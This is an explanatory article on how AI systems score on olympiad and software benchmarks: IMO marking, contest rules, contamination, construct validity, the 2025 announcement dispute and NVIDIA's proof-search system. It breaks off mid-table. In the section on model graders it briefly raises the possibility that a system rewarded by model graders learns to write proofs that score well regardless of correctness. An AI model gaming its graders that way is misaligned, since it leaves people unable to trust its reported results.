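# AI systems on olympiad and software-engineering benchmarks: what scores on the IMO, ICPC and SWE-bench do and do not show

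## What do these contests and coding tests ask, and how is a score made?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) often report how their systems do on tests that people already found hard. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly mathematics contest for school students. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is a programming contest for university teams, and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is its counterpart for school students. Researchers built SWE-bench in 2023 from real faults in published software, and it has no human contestants. Most of the systems tested are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more text, including proofs and computer code. A medal or percentage means little without the test's rules, which differ a good deal from one test to another.

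### The contests

The IMO began in Romania in 1959 with seven countries. It now draws more than 600 students, at most six from each country. They have four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two consecutive days. The IMO's *Regulations* allow them pens, rulers and compasses, but not books, calculators or computers. The problems should be new, and everyone who has seen them must keep them secret until the contest is over.

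Each answer at the IMO is a written proof, which earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7, with some credit for partial progress. A perfect score on the six problems is 42. The leaders of the contestant's team and coordinators provided by the host country mark the proofs independently, using the same marking scheme, and then have to agree on a score. If they can't, the dispute goes to senior coordinators and finally to the Jury, which consists of all the team leaders and a chair.

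After the marking, the Jury sets the cutoffs so that about half of the contestants win a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. Giving medals to more than half takes a two-thirds vote. In 2026 the total was slightly over half, with 349 medals for 666 contestants. In 2015 the Jury began to vote on bar charts of medal numbers that left out the scores, to make self-interested voting less likely (Myers, *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*, 2026). The cutoffs below come from the IMO's *Results* and, for 2026, from the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026).

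| Year | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24 | 19 | 12 |
| 2022 | 34 | 29 | 23 |
| 2023 | 32 | 25 | 18 |
| 2024 | 29 | 22 | 16 |
| 2025 | 35 | 28 | 19 |
| 2026 | 29 | 23 | 16 |

At the IMO, a contestant with 24 points took gold in 2021 and would have taken bronze in 2025. In 2026, one British student scored 29, exactly the gold cutoff, with four complete solutions and one point on a fifth problem. The same score earned silver in 2025. A "gold-medal score" therefore ranks an AI system against the teenagers who took a particular year's paper. Points totals are not much easier to compare across years, since a paper on which 24 points wins gold was presumably harder than one on which it wins bronze.

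In the ICPC, teams of three share one computer for five hours and write programs for ten or more problems. The judges run each submission on test data that the team can't see and accept or reject it, without grading the quality of its argument. Under the University of Waterloo's *ACM International Collegiate Programming Contest Rules (unofficial)*, the output has to be correct for all the test data, so a program that fails one case out of 100 earns nothing.

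Under the ICPC rules for the 2026 World Finals, teams are ranked by the number of problems they solve, with ties broken by lowest total time. Each solved problem adds the minutes from the start of the contest until a solution is accepted, plus 20 minutes for each earlier rejected attempt, except those that failed to compile (that is, to turn into a runnable program). A team that solves a problem at minute 90 on its third try therefore adds 130 minutes to its total. Rejected attempts on a problem the team never solves add no time. The top four teams receive gold medals, regardless of their scores.

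Scoring at the IOI is more lenient. Contestants work alone on two days, with five hours for three tasks each day. Each task is worth 100 points, for a total of 600, and its points are divided among subtasks. Within a subtask, a program normally gets the score of its worst test case, so failing one case can reduce the subtask score to zero. The task score adds up the contestant's best result on each subtask across all submissions. In an example from the 2026 IOI rules, a contestant's first program earns 30 and 10 points on two subtasks and the second earns 0 and 40, so the task score is 70, more than either program earned alone. Contestants may submit up to 50 times per task, with no time penalty for a wrong answer. In 2025 the cutoff for a gold medal was 438.30 points, according to the IOI's statistics, and 28 of 330 contestants reached it.

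### Software repairs

A repository holds a software project's code and the history of changes to it. An issue is a report that someone files with the project, usually to describe a bug or ask for a feature. A patch is a set of code changes that may resolve an issue. A unit test is a small program that runs one piece of the code and checks the result.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) collects 2,294 issues that had already been fixed in 12 popular software projects written in Python. The AI system receives the text of an issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a patch. Software then applies the patch and runs the task's tests. The issue counts as resolved only if all the tests pass, with no partial credit, as in the ICPC. The score is the percentage of issues resolved.

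Running tests is an easy and consistent way to grade even a thousand systems, but it covers only what the tests check. A faulty patch gets full credit if no test exposes the fault, whereas an IMO coordinator takes points off for a gap in a proof even if the conclusion is true.

### Some terms

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. One example is SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human reviewers screened. An IMO paper also becomes a benchmark when developers give its six problems to a model and mark the answers out of 42. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the practice to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US defence research agency, needed to know whether the AI projects it funded were making progress. It began to have them scored on data that the researchers hadn't seen.

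The system being tested is usually a model combined with a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools, repeats attempts, checks answers and chooses what to submit. Entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard range from simple loops around a model to systems that make several attempts and review them. To compare models, the benchmark's maintainers also run each one in the same minimal scaffold, which provides only a command line. *Test-time compute* is the computing power a system uses while working on a task, rather than during training. A system that writes 50 proofs of one olympiad problem and submits the best uses roughly 50 times as much as a system that writes one, before counting the computing power needed to choose among them.

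*Contamination* is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. For example, the fixes used to build SWE-bench are on public web pages of the kind that developers collect to train models. *Saturation* occurs when scores are so near the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates systems. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, is saturated because the best methods now reach about 99.87% accuracy.

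*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, points out that when construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. Freiesleben and Zezulka give an example from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its contest let a model make five guesses per picture, so "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" earned full marks for a photograph of a miniature schnauzer, though it is hard to call that recognising what is in the picture.

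### Three claims from one number

People use a score to claim that a system did these tasks under these conditions, that it would do similar new tasks, or that it can do the job the tasks are meant to represent. They can easily confuse these claims because they cite the same score for all three.

In July 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) reported that an advanced version of its model Gemini Deep Think had solved five of that year's six IMO problems, for 35 points, and that IMO coordinators had marked the proofs by the criteria they use for students. To accept a claim like this about past performance, a reader needs sound marking and a full account of the conditions: how long the system ran, what tools it had and how many attempts it made. The result does not by itself show how the system would do on next year's problems.

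Whether the system would do similar new tasks is a statistical question. Freiesleben and Zezulka write a benchmark result as an average error over *n* test items:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, xᵢ a task, yᵢ its correct answer, and ℓ a measure of how far the model's answer is off. The goal is to estimate R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average error over all tasks of that kind, including those nobody has written yet. The measured average is a good estimate if the model is independent of the test items (it hasn't trained on them, for instance), the items are independent random draws from a single population, and there are enough of them. Weaker conditions are sometimes enough.

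A jury chooses the problems on an IMO paper, so they aren't a random sample, and there are only six. A system able to solve half of all such problems would get five or six of them right by luck about one year in nine. SWE-bench has far more items, but they all come from 12 Python projects, and anyone can look up the answers.

NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy in its *New Report* of February 2026. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because it includes the uncertainty from which questions were chosen. Some pairs of models that NIST compared may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

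The IOI addresses the same gap by forbidding contestants to work out the hidden test data and then write a program to fit it. It counts this as cheating only if the program would do significantly worse on an equivalent set of test cases. A benchmark can apply the same check by collecting fresh items. Researchers did this for ImageNet, gathering new photographs by the original method. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that well-known models did about 11 to 14% worse on the new photographs, but the order of the models stayed the same. In general, a benchmark's ranking of models is probably safer to rely on than their scores.

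The claim that a system can do the job needs a different kind of evidence than more test items of the same sort can supply. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, borrows the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle that any set of observations fits rival descriptions that agree on every case so far and disagree on the next. Thirty-five points at the IMO fit both "good at mathematics" and "good at problems that a gifted teenager can finish in an afternoon". Another hundred olympiad problems wouldn't separate these descriptions, but a research problem might.

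The thing being evaluated also changes between the benchmark and the job. A benchmark may test a bare model, but a customer uses a product built around it, and the result that matters is the work after a person has reviewed it. Reynolds argues that good evidence for each step doesn't add up to good evidence for the whole, unless each study ends where the next begins. In his example from law, vendors advertised research tools as free of hallucinations (invented content) because of how they had built them, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

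This is why the burden of evidence grows. A claim about similar tasks requires the marking to be right, and a claim about the job, when it rests on a score, requires everything that the claim about similar tasks does. Freiesleben and Zezulka, following the measurement theorist Michael Kane, compare the steps to the spans of a bridge. If one step fails, the conclusion can fail even if the other steps are sound.

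*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) applied Kane's steps to a capability scale built from many AI benchmarks, with mixed results. The scoring step failed because six of the nine anchor benchmarks that could be tested worked differently for models of different release years. Generalisation wasn't established. The step from the scale to capability outside the tests passed, partly because the scale rose with release date across 757 models (a rank correlation of 0.88) and partly because it tracked two outside criteria. The link with release date is weak support, because anything that grew over the same years, including contamination, would also correlate with release date. The outside criteria are stronger evidence, and they suggest that a pooled scale can track something real even when its parts are faulty.

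Observing the work directly can also support the claim about the job. A company that tries a coding tool on a sample of its own bugs and counts how many of the fixes its engineers keep has evidence about that job, whatever the tool scored on SWE-bench.

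## Who uses these scores, and for what decisions?

AI developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, partly to show that it beats their previous one and its rivals. They also use the scores in decisions about safety. OpenAI writes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that it reports results on a range of tests with every release, and that accurate measurement matters for decisions under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for judging whether a model could help cause severe harm and what safeguards it needs.

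A coding score that is too low or too high can mislead decisions about a model's safeguards. Suppose a model can properly fix 70 faults out of 100, but the tests require details missing from the task description and reject 20 of the fixes, so the model scores 50%. The people deciding might conclude that it can't yet do much engineering work on its own, and release it with too few restrictions. Scores can also be too high, because tests accept half-finished fixes or because of contamination. A company might then restrict a model that poses little danger, or trust it with work it does badly, such as checking code for security holes. Which error is worse depends on what the score is used to argue. A score that is too low is more dangerous when it is used to argue that a model is safe because it can't do something.

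OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and found that some tests were too strict and others too lax. It has withdrawn its advice to use SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI doesn't name a score at which it would hold back a model, so outsiders can't easily tell how much any one benchmark counts in that decision.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation, uses SWE-bench Pro for a public dashboard of AI progress. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, CAIS explains that models were nearing the ceiling on SWE-bench Verified and that it wants the dashboard to ground discussions of AI safety. Like the maintainers of SWE-bench, CAIS runs every model in the same command-line scaffold, which can change the ranking. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 led Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 57.7% to 53.4% in the developers' own figures, but Claude led by 56.7% to 50.5% in the CAIS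 scaffold.

Someone deciding which of the two models to watch more closely would reach opposite conclusions depending on which set of figures they used. Comparing the models on the shared scaffold is fairer, but for a safety decision each model's higher figure may matter more, because people who want to misuse a model won't limit themselves to a simple scaffold. Faulty tasks remain a problem with any scaffold.

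### Why contests attract developers

Contest problems are new on the day, unlike the fixes behind SWE-bench. Hundreds of people take the same contest, so a developer can see how hard each problem was for humans. In 2025, only six of the 630 IMO contestants got full marks on the last problem, as Willison notes in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

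OpenAI's IMO team gave further reasons in the Scientific American interview *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* One was that people agree more easily on whether a proof is correct than on whether a poem is good. The team also hoped that general methods that could solve hard mathematics problems would work in other fields.

IMO results also carry prestige. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) notes that many winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, once competed at the IMO. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an investor in OpenAI recalls that an IMO gold medal was already on the slides when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pitched to the firm in 2021. Before the 2025 contest, the research organisation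 Epoch AI warned in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* that the results most likely to generate hype weren't necessarily those that would tell us something new.

### The Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize

Some researchers had made the gold medal an explicit target well before any company came close to it. Daniel Selsam, then at Microsoft Research, co-founded the IMO Grand Challenge. In Quanta Magazine's *At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold*, he said that IMO problems were the hardest that smart people could learn to solve somewhat reliably. The challenge relied on Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, guessed in 2020 that it would "probably get a zero" if it entered that year's contest.

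The proposed rules of the IMO Grand Challenge avoided arguments about marking. The AI would receive each problem in Lean and have to return a proof that Lean could check within ten minutes, about as long as a human judge takes. It would get no partial credit. It would have the same time as the contestants and couldn't consult the internet, but could use any amount of computing power. Its makers would have to release it as open source before the first day so that others could reproduce the result.

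In November 2023 the trading firm XTX Markets set up the $10 million Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize with a similar goal. Under its rules, half the money goes to the first AI model to perform at IMO gold standard in a competition the organisers have approved. There are also smaller prizes for progress, and entrants must share their work publicly to win any prize. In June 2026 the AIMO Prize (2026) announced another contest, with six IMO-style problems and proofs marked by experts. Only models built on a few fully open model families can enter.

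Both schemes use the gold medal to push research towards openness. The Google and OpenAI systems that reached gold-medal scores in 2025 wouldn't have qualified for either, because the companies hadn't released them. They also wrote their proofs in ordinary language, which the Grand Challenge didn't allow.

### The announcements of July 2025

About two weeks before the 2025 IMO, mathematicians on a forum for Lean users were worrying about how companies would report their AI systems' results. In *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025*, a discussion opened by Jiang (2025), Joseph Myers, who had chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems, said that the coordinators who marked students' work on a problem should also mark the AI's proofs of it. He also said that if the AI made many attempts, the AI rather than a person should choose which to submit. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London,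 a member of the Grand Challenge team, added that nobody would know which companies had tried, done badly and kept quiet.

The IMO invited several AI companies to a side event at the contest, on Australia's Sunshine Coast, where they privately tested their models on the new problems. Google took part officially and had its proofs marked by IMO coordinators, but OpenAI did not take part officially. Its researcher Noam Brown, whose statement Willison reproduces, said that the IMO had emailed OpenAI about two months earlier to propose a formal version of the contest in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language. According to Brown, nobody approached the company about a natural-language option.

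OpenAI therefore arranged its own marking. Three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently and had to agree on the score, according to its researcher Alexander Wei, whose announcement Willison covers in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. Wei also published the proofs so anyone could check them. He announced the result at about 6 p.m. eastern Australian time on Saturday 19 July. A problem-setter and marker at the contest complains in *IMO 2025* (2025) that this was within an hour of the students receiving their medals.

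Myers spoke to the IMO's secretary general, Ria van Huffel, at the closing party, and she was happy for him to pass on the general feeling of the Jury and coordinators that it was "rude and inappropriate" for developers to announce results so close to the contest. Myers wrote in the discussion Jiang had opened that the coordinators thought companies should wait at least a week after the closing ceremony, but he stressed that he couldn't speak for the IMO or its Board. In another thread on the forum, *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal* (Asher, 2025), Buzzard called OpenAI's haste "quite distasteful".

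Brown replied that OpenAI had spoken before publishing to a member of the IMO Board, who asked it to wait until after the award ceremony, and that it had done so. He wrote, "At no point did anyone request that we announce later than that."

Google published its result on Monday 21 July. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company had waited because of the Board's "original request" that all AI labs hold their results until independent experts had verified them and the students had received the acclaim they deserved. He said Google now had permission to publish. Thang Luong, a Google DeepMind researcher, also cited respect for the students in Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

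These accounts can all be true, because the Board may have given its request to the companies that were cooperating while one member told OpenAI something less strict. It is unclear whether the fuller request reached OpenAI, though the company could have asked. Google's two-day wait was also well short of the week the coordinators wanted.

How the proofs were marked matters more for interpreting the scores than whether the companies behaved courteously, and even official marking covers only the proofs. In a closing-day statement, the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that the organisation "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing power a company used, whether people helped and whether anyone could reproduce the result.

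Dolinar's statement mentions a presentation "later this morning", so he had probably issued it hours before OpenAI announced anything. That timing suggests he wasn't rebuffing OpenAI, although The Sizzle's *World student math competition disses OpenAI over AI claims* (2025) presented the statement that way. His caveat was about AI companies in general and applies to Google's result too.

The row made other organisers wary. According to the minutes of an IOI (2025) committee meeting that month, one member described the backlash at the IMO as a cautionary tale, citing complaints about transparency, advance notice and attention drawn away from the children. At the 2026 IMO, companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam and had to submit their answers by a deadline, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому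 математичному конкурсі* (2026). The Chinese company Huawei announced its result two days after the IMO reported its closing ceremony, about as long as Google had waited the year before. The IMO's relations with OpenAI seem to have recovered, since the IMO (2026) announced before the contest that the company would give the gold medallists ChatGPT subscriptions.

### A forecast about gold

A gold medal is also useful to forecasters, because it is a fairly clear event with a date. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky both study the dangers of advanced AI, but Yudkowsky thought a sudden jump in ability was more likely than Christiano did. They looked for a prediction they disagreed on that could soon be tested, and in November 2021 they chose the IMO.

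In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave a less than 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would reach gold at any IMO from 2022 to 2025, and a less than 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave a more than 16% chance that an AI would be capable of gold by the end of 2025.

Christiano proposed to score the outcome in bits, a measure of how strongly evidence favours one forecaster over another. If an AI reached gold, Yudkowsky would earn

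log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit,

so an observer who had trusted the two men equally would now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. If none did, Christiano would earn

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits,

a factor of only about 1.1. He later added that it would be reasonable not to update much either way, since neither of them had thought about the question carefully.

He also said in advance how a gold medal would change his other forecasts. His probability of "transformative" AI by 2040 (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) might rise from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff" (a very rapid jump to powerful AI) might rise from 30% to 50%. A silver or bronze medal would change neither probability.

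The prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* resolved to yes after the July 2025 results, with Christiano's confirmation, according to a comment under his post. The terms needed some interpretation. Christiano commented on the market that people were confusing "end of 2025" with "before the 2025 IMO", and said he had meant an AI built before the contest. His forecast had also borrowed conditions from the Grand Challenge, whose open-source requirement Yudkowsky had objected to from the start.

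Yudkowsky's forecast was therefore better by one bit. That isn't much evidence, because about one in twelve events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives an 8% chance will happen. Wei told Sequoia Capital that in his first week at OpenAI he had thought a gold medal in 2025 "really unlikely".

The outcome did less to settle the underlying disagreement. Both companies' systems failed on the sixth problem in 2025, and Christiano had said that a gold medal without the hardest problems would change his view less, though in the same direction. He had also warned that the bet was weak evidence on whether progress is gradual in fields that attract a lot of investment, since theorem proving hadn't been one of them.

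Christiano had also pointed out that a machine might get gold by luck, in a year when enough of the problems happened to suit it. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that something like this happened, because the five problems that the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, and the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. If that is right, the outcome of the bet depended partly on which problems the Jury chose.

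## How have AI systems done at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and who marked the proofs?

The highest score a developer reported for an AI system at the IMO rose from 28 points out of 42 in 2024 to 35 in 2025 and 42 in 2026. Over the same years, the systems got less time and less human help, and the IMO began to mark some of their proofs itself. The table lists results companies reported for their own systems.

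| Year | System | Score | Gold cutoff | Time allowed | Form of input | Who marked the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 28 | 29 | No fixed limit; up to three days used | Formal language, translated by hand | Two mathematicians |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 35 | 35 | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Ordinary language | IMO coordinators |
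| 2025 | Experimental model (OpenAI) | 35 | 35 | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Ordinary language | Three former IMO medallists |
| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 (Xiaohongshu) | 42 | 29 | Until a deadline | Presumably ordinary language | The IMO, according to the company |
| 2026 | Celia (Huawei) | 42 | 29 | Until a deadline | Presumably ordinary language | Probably the IMO |
| 2026 | Nemotron system (NVIDIA) | 30 | 29 | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Ordinary language | The IMO, according to the company |

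### From silver to full marks

In 2024 Google DeepMind ran two programs on the IMO problems. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, the proof-checking language of the IMO Grand Challenge. AlphaGeometry 2 paired a language model with a program that derives geometric facts by fixed rules. Together they solved four of the six problems completely and scored no points on the other two. According to Google's announcement, Joseph Myers and the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers marked the proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) notes that the total was one point below the gold cutoff.

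The programs' results were only loosely comparable with students' results. People translated the problems into formal language before the programs started, and some solutions took up to three days, while students have nine hours for the whole paper. Willison found the 2025 result "much more impressive" because a single model achieved it within the time limit and without the translation.

In 2025 the systems from Google and OpenAI read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without tools. Both solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. Each scored 35 points, exactly the gold cutoff, so losing one point would have meant silver.

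Only Google's marks came from the IMO's coordinators. Dawn quotes Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirming Google's 35 points, but the quote came from Google. The three former medallists marked OpenAI's proofs in what The Decoder describes as an internal test.

Neither system was publicly available at the time, and the models that were did much worse. None of those tested in *MathArena* (2025) reached 40% on the same paper, which is just under 17 points. A bronze medal required 19 that year.

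The first perfect scores came in 2026, from two Chinese companies. Xiaohongshu, which runs the social network RedNote, and Huawei each announced 42 points, according to an AFP story in Lecourrier.vn, *Pour la première fois, des IA obtiennent 100% au plus prestigieux concours* (2026). Seven human contestants also got full marks. Xiaohongshu said it had sent its solutions to the organisers for marking and that the rules strictly forbade human intervention during the test. It called its result the first perfect score by a language model "under the IMO's official judging process", according to the English version of the story in The Standard, *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

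There is less evidence for Huawei's score, which rests on the company's own announcement. The IMO probably marked Huawei's proofs too, since the story treats both companies as entrants under the same rules. However, the IMO doesn't seem to have published a list of AI entrants with their marks, and its closing notice congratulates the students and thanks the coordinators.

Xiaohongshu's perfect score of 42 is also easy to misattribute. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, attributes it to dots-note-3.0, the lightest model of its family, which the company promised to release. According to DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026), the score came from a branch of that model inside a purpose-built scaffold, which generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. The released model is therefore not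 the system that achieved the score.

Neither Google nor OpenAI seems to have announced an official result in 2026, though both may still have taken part. Three days after the contest closed, AFP reported that Huawei and Xiaohongshu were the first AI developers to publish scores and that others might follow. There is no public list of entrants, so Kevin Buzzard's worry about companies that do badly and keep quiet still applies.

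Deedy Das, a partner at the American investment firm Menlo Ventures, wrote on LinkedIn that he had given the 2026 problems to four leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and that all four had scored 42. He concluded that AI had moved well beyond the mathematics of the IMO. His firm has invested in Anthropic, so he isn't neutral, and it is unclear who marked the proofs or how many attempts each model had. The scores are plausible, but they aren't comparable with marks from IMO coordinators.

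### How NVIDIA's system worked

The chipmaker NVIDIA scored much lower in 2026 but documented its entry far better. Moshkov and colleagues released the trained models, training data, code and submitted proofs, so outsiders can examine what Dolinar had said the IMO couldn't validate, such as the computing power a company used.

The system used three versions of one language model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. One was already publicly available. NVIDIA trained another on 414,890 worked examples generated by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model. About 70% of those examples trained it to judge proofs or to judge other judgments, and the rest trained it to write and revise proofs. NVIDIA trained the third by reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems, rewarding it for proofs that a model judged to be good. None had access to Lean, other tools or the internet during the contest.

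For each IMO problem, the system worked as follows:

1. Each version wrote 16 proofs from each of eight prompts, which suggested different strategies, such as proving smaller results first or searching for counterexamples. That made 3 × 8 × 16 = 384 first attempts.
2. The two specially trained versions judged every proof eight times each. A judgment was 1 for a complete and correct proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal error. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments were 1.
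3. If no proof passed, the system took up to 16 of the highest-ranked proofs so far and attached up to eight of the written criticisms to each. Every version then wrote four revisions of each proof, which made up to 16 × 3 × 4 = 192 new attempts. The judging began again, for at most eight rounds in all.
4. The search ended with up to three finalists, one from each version. All three versions marked each finalist 16 times on the IMO's scale from 0 to 7. The system submitted the proof with the highest average over these 48 marks, and the shorter proof if there was a tie.

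NVIDIA split the first attempts among three versions because more attempts from a single version added little in its tests, while another version often solved problems the first couldn't.

The system produced its submitted proof of Problem 1 after 5.57 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Problem 6 took 312 million tokens, and the resulting proof turned out to be nearly worthless. The system had produced all six submitted proofs after 707 million tokens and 1,464 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one NVIDIA GB200 chip running for an hour). It then finished the rounds already under way and kept searching for better proofs of Problems 3 and 6, which brought the total to about 2.31 billion tokens and 4,800 GPU-hours. That is equivalent to about 530 chips running through both exam sessions.

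The official graders gave full marks to four of the six proofs and one point each to the answers to Problems 3 and 6. Students also found those two problems hard. On each, five of the six British contestants scored 0 or 1, according to marks published by the British Mathematical Olympiad.

NVIDIA's system scored 30 points, one above the gold cutoff. Two of those points were partial credit, one on each of two problems. The IMO Grand Challenge would have given no partial credit, so under its marking the system would have scored 28 and missed gold by one point, as Google's programs did in 2024.

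More time would have helped the system a little. Its four complete proofs had passed the final selection within 76 minutes of the start of their sessions and its other two answers within 100 minutes, and it found nothing better before the deadline. NVIDIA let it continue afterwards. Its answer to Problem 3 never improved, but after 8 hours and 25 minutes it produced a better answer to Problem 6. A panel of independent mathematicians gave that answer 4 points out of 7 without having the official marking scheme, so the resulting total of 33 is only an estimate.

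### How closely do human markers agree?

IMO coordinators have two advantages over a company's own graders. They use the same marking scheme for AI systems as for students, and the company whose score is at stake doesn't choose them. OpenAI's three medallists had to agree, which was a reasonable safeguard, but they presumably worked without the official scheme.

A marking scheme matters less for a complete proof than for a partial one. It is mostly used to decide how many points an unfinished or faulty argument deserves, and mathematicians can usually tell without it whether a proof is complete. OpenAI published the five proofs it claimed were complete, and no one seems to have found a serious gap in them. Its score of 35 points is therefore probably right, even though no IMO coordinator awarded it.

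Experts agree much less closely on faulty proofs. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had two experts independently mark 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The experts gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions. Their marks were within one point on 85% and within two points on 94%.

These solutions were harder to mark than most because most of each one looked sound. The researchers had started from correct proofs, picked a target mark at random and planted errors that should bring the proof down to that mark under the marking scheme. Even so, the result helps explain why the IMO has team leaders and coordinators agree on each mark. A one-point margin for gold also seems less secure when it depends on partial credit, as NVIDIA's did, although official marks should be more consistent than those of one expert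 working alone.

### Can language models mark proofs?

Marking by people is slow and expensive, so developers often use a *model grader*, a language model that marks another model's answers. NVIDIA's contest entry officially scored 30 points. The system's own judgments during the contest implied a score of about 32, and a separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, which marked the proofs after the contest, also gave it about 32.

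The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6. If the model graders gave full marks for the other four proofs, they must have given these two about four points when they deserved two. Because graders from four companies made this error, Moshkov and colleagues think it reflects a blind spot shared by the models rather than noise in one of them.

The judging panel was better at deciding whether a proof was complete, and it was right on all six problems. It accepted the four proofs that earned full marks and never unanimously accepted a proof of Problem 3 or 6, so the search on those two continued until the deadline. The graders went wrong only in estimating partial credit. Their error of two points out of 42 is small, but it is twice the margin by which the system won gold.

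NVIDIA also tested its panel on 300 proofs from a practice run on 30 problems. It counted a proof as correct if the jury of three outside models gave it 7 points. The table shows how the errors changed with the strictness of the rule.

| Who judged, and how many votes a proof needed | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| General version alone, 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
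| Both specialised versions, 16 of 16 (used at the IMO) | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both specialised versions, 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Both specialised versions, 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The panel rejected four in five correct proofs, which suited this system because accepting an incorrect proof ends the search on that problem. A correct proof that the panel rejects usually stays near the top of the pool, where the system can revise it or submit it in the end.

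The 1.1% figure makes the accepted proofs look more reliable than they were. The panel accepted 25 of the 300 proofs, and the jury gave two of those (8%) less than full marks. One had a minor slip and got 6 points. The other got 0, because it relied on a false claim about symmetry and a counterexample refuted its answer. Each of the three versions of Nemotron had judged both proofs perfect eight times out of eight, so more votes from them would probably not have exposed the errors.

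These error rates themselves depend on a jury of language models that overmarked the same two IMO proofs as the panel, so the true rates could be higher. Training may add to the problem, because a system rewarded for high marks from model graders may learn to write proofs that score well whether or not they are correct.

### A test with planted errors

Ospanov and colleagues, most of whom work at Huawei, used their 48 faulty solutions to compare model graders with human experts. They measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa:

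κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / 49

Here Oᵢⱼ is how often one marker gives *i* points and the other gives *j*, and Eᵢⱼ is how often that would happen by chance, given how often each marker uses each mark. The weight wᵢⱼ is larger for larger disagreements, with a three-point difference counting nine times as much as a one-point difference. Perfect agreement gives κ = 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The two experts reached 0.76, and the paper cites 0.70 as acceptable for automated marking in ordinary education.

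The models marked the solutions in two settings, one with a correct solution and the marking scheme, and one with only the problem and the solution to be marked. Each model marked every solution 16 times, and the researchers also looked at single marks, averages and the most frequent mark. In the ordinary runs, no model reached 0.70 even with the marking scheme, and the best score without it was 0.53.

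NVIDIA's graders worked without reference solutions or official marking schemes, which is closer to the harder setting and may be part of the reason they misjudged partial credit. But some small models, such as GPT-5-mini, did better without this material, because when given it they often couldn't follow the correct solution and invented content.

The next table shows results for four models that had the marking scheme. The ordinary method takes the most frequent of 16 marks. A positive average error means the model's marks were too high on average.

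| Grader | κ, ordinary method | Average error in points | κ, new method | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.66 | −0.60 |
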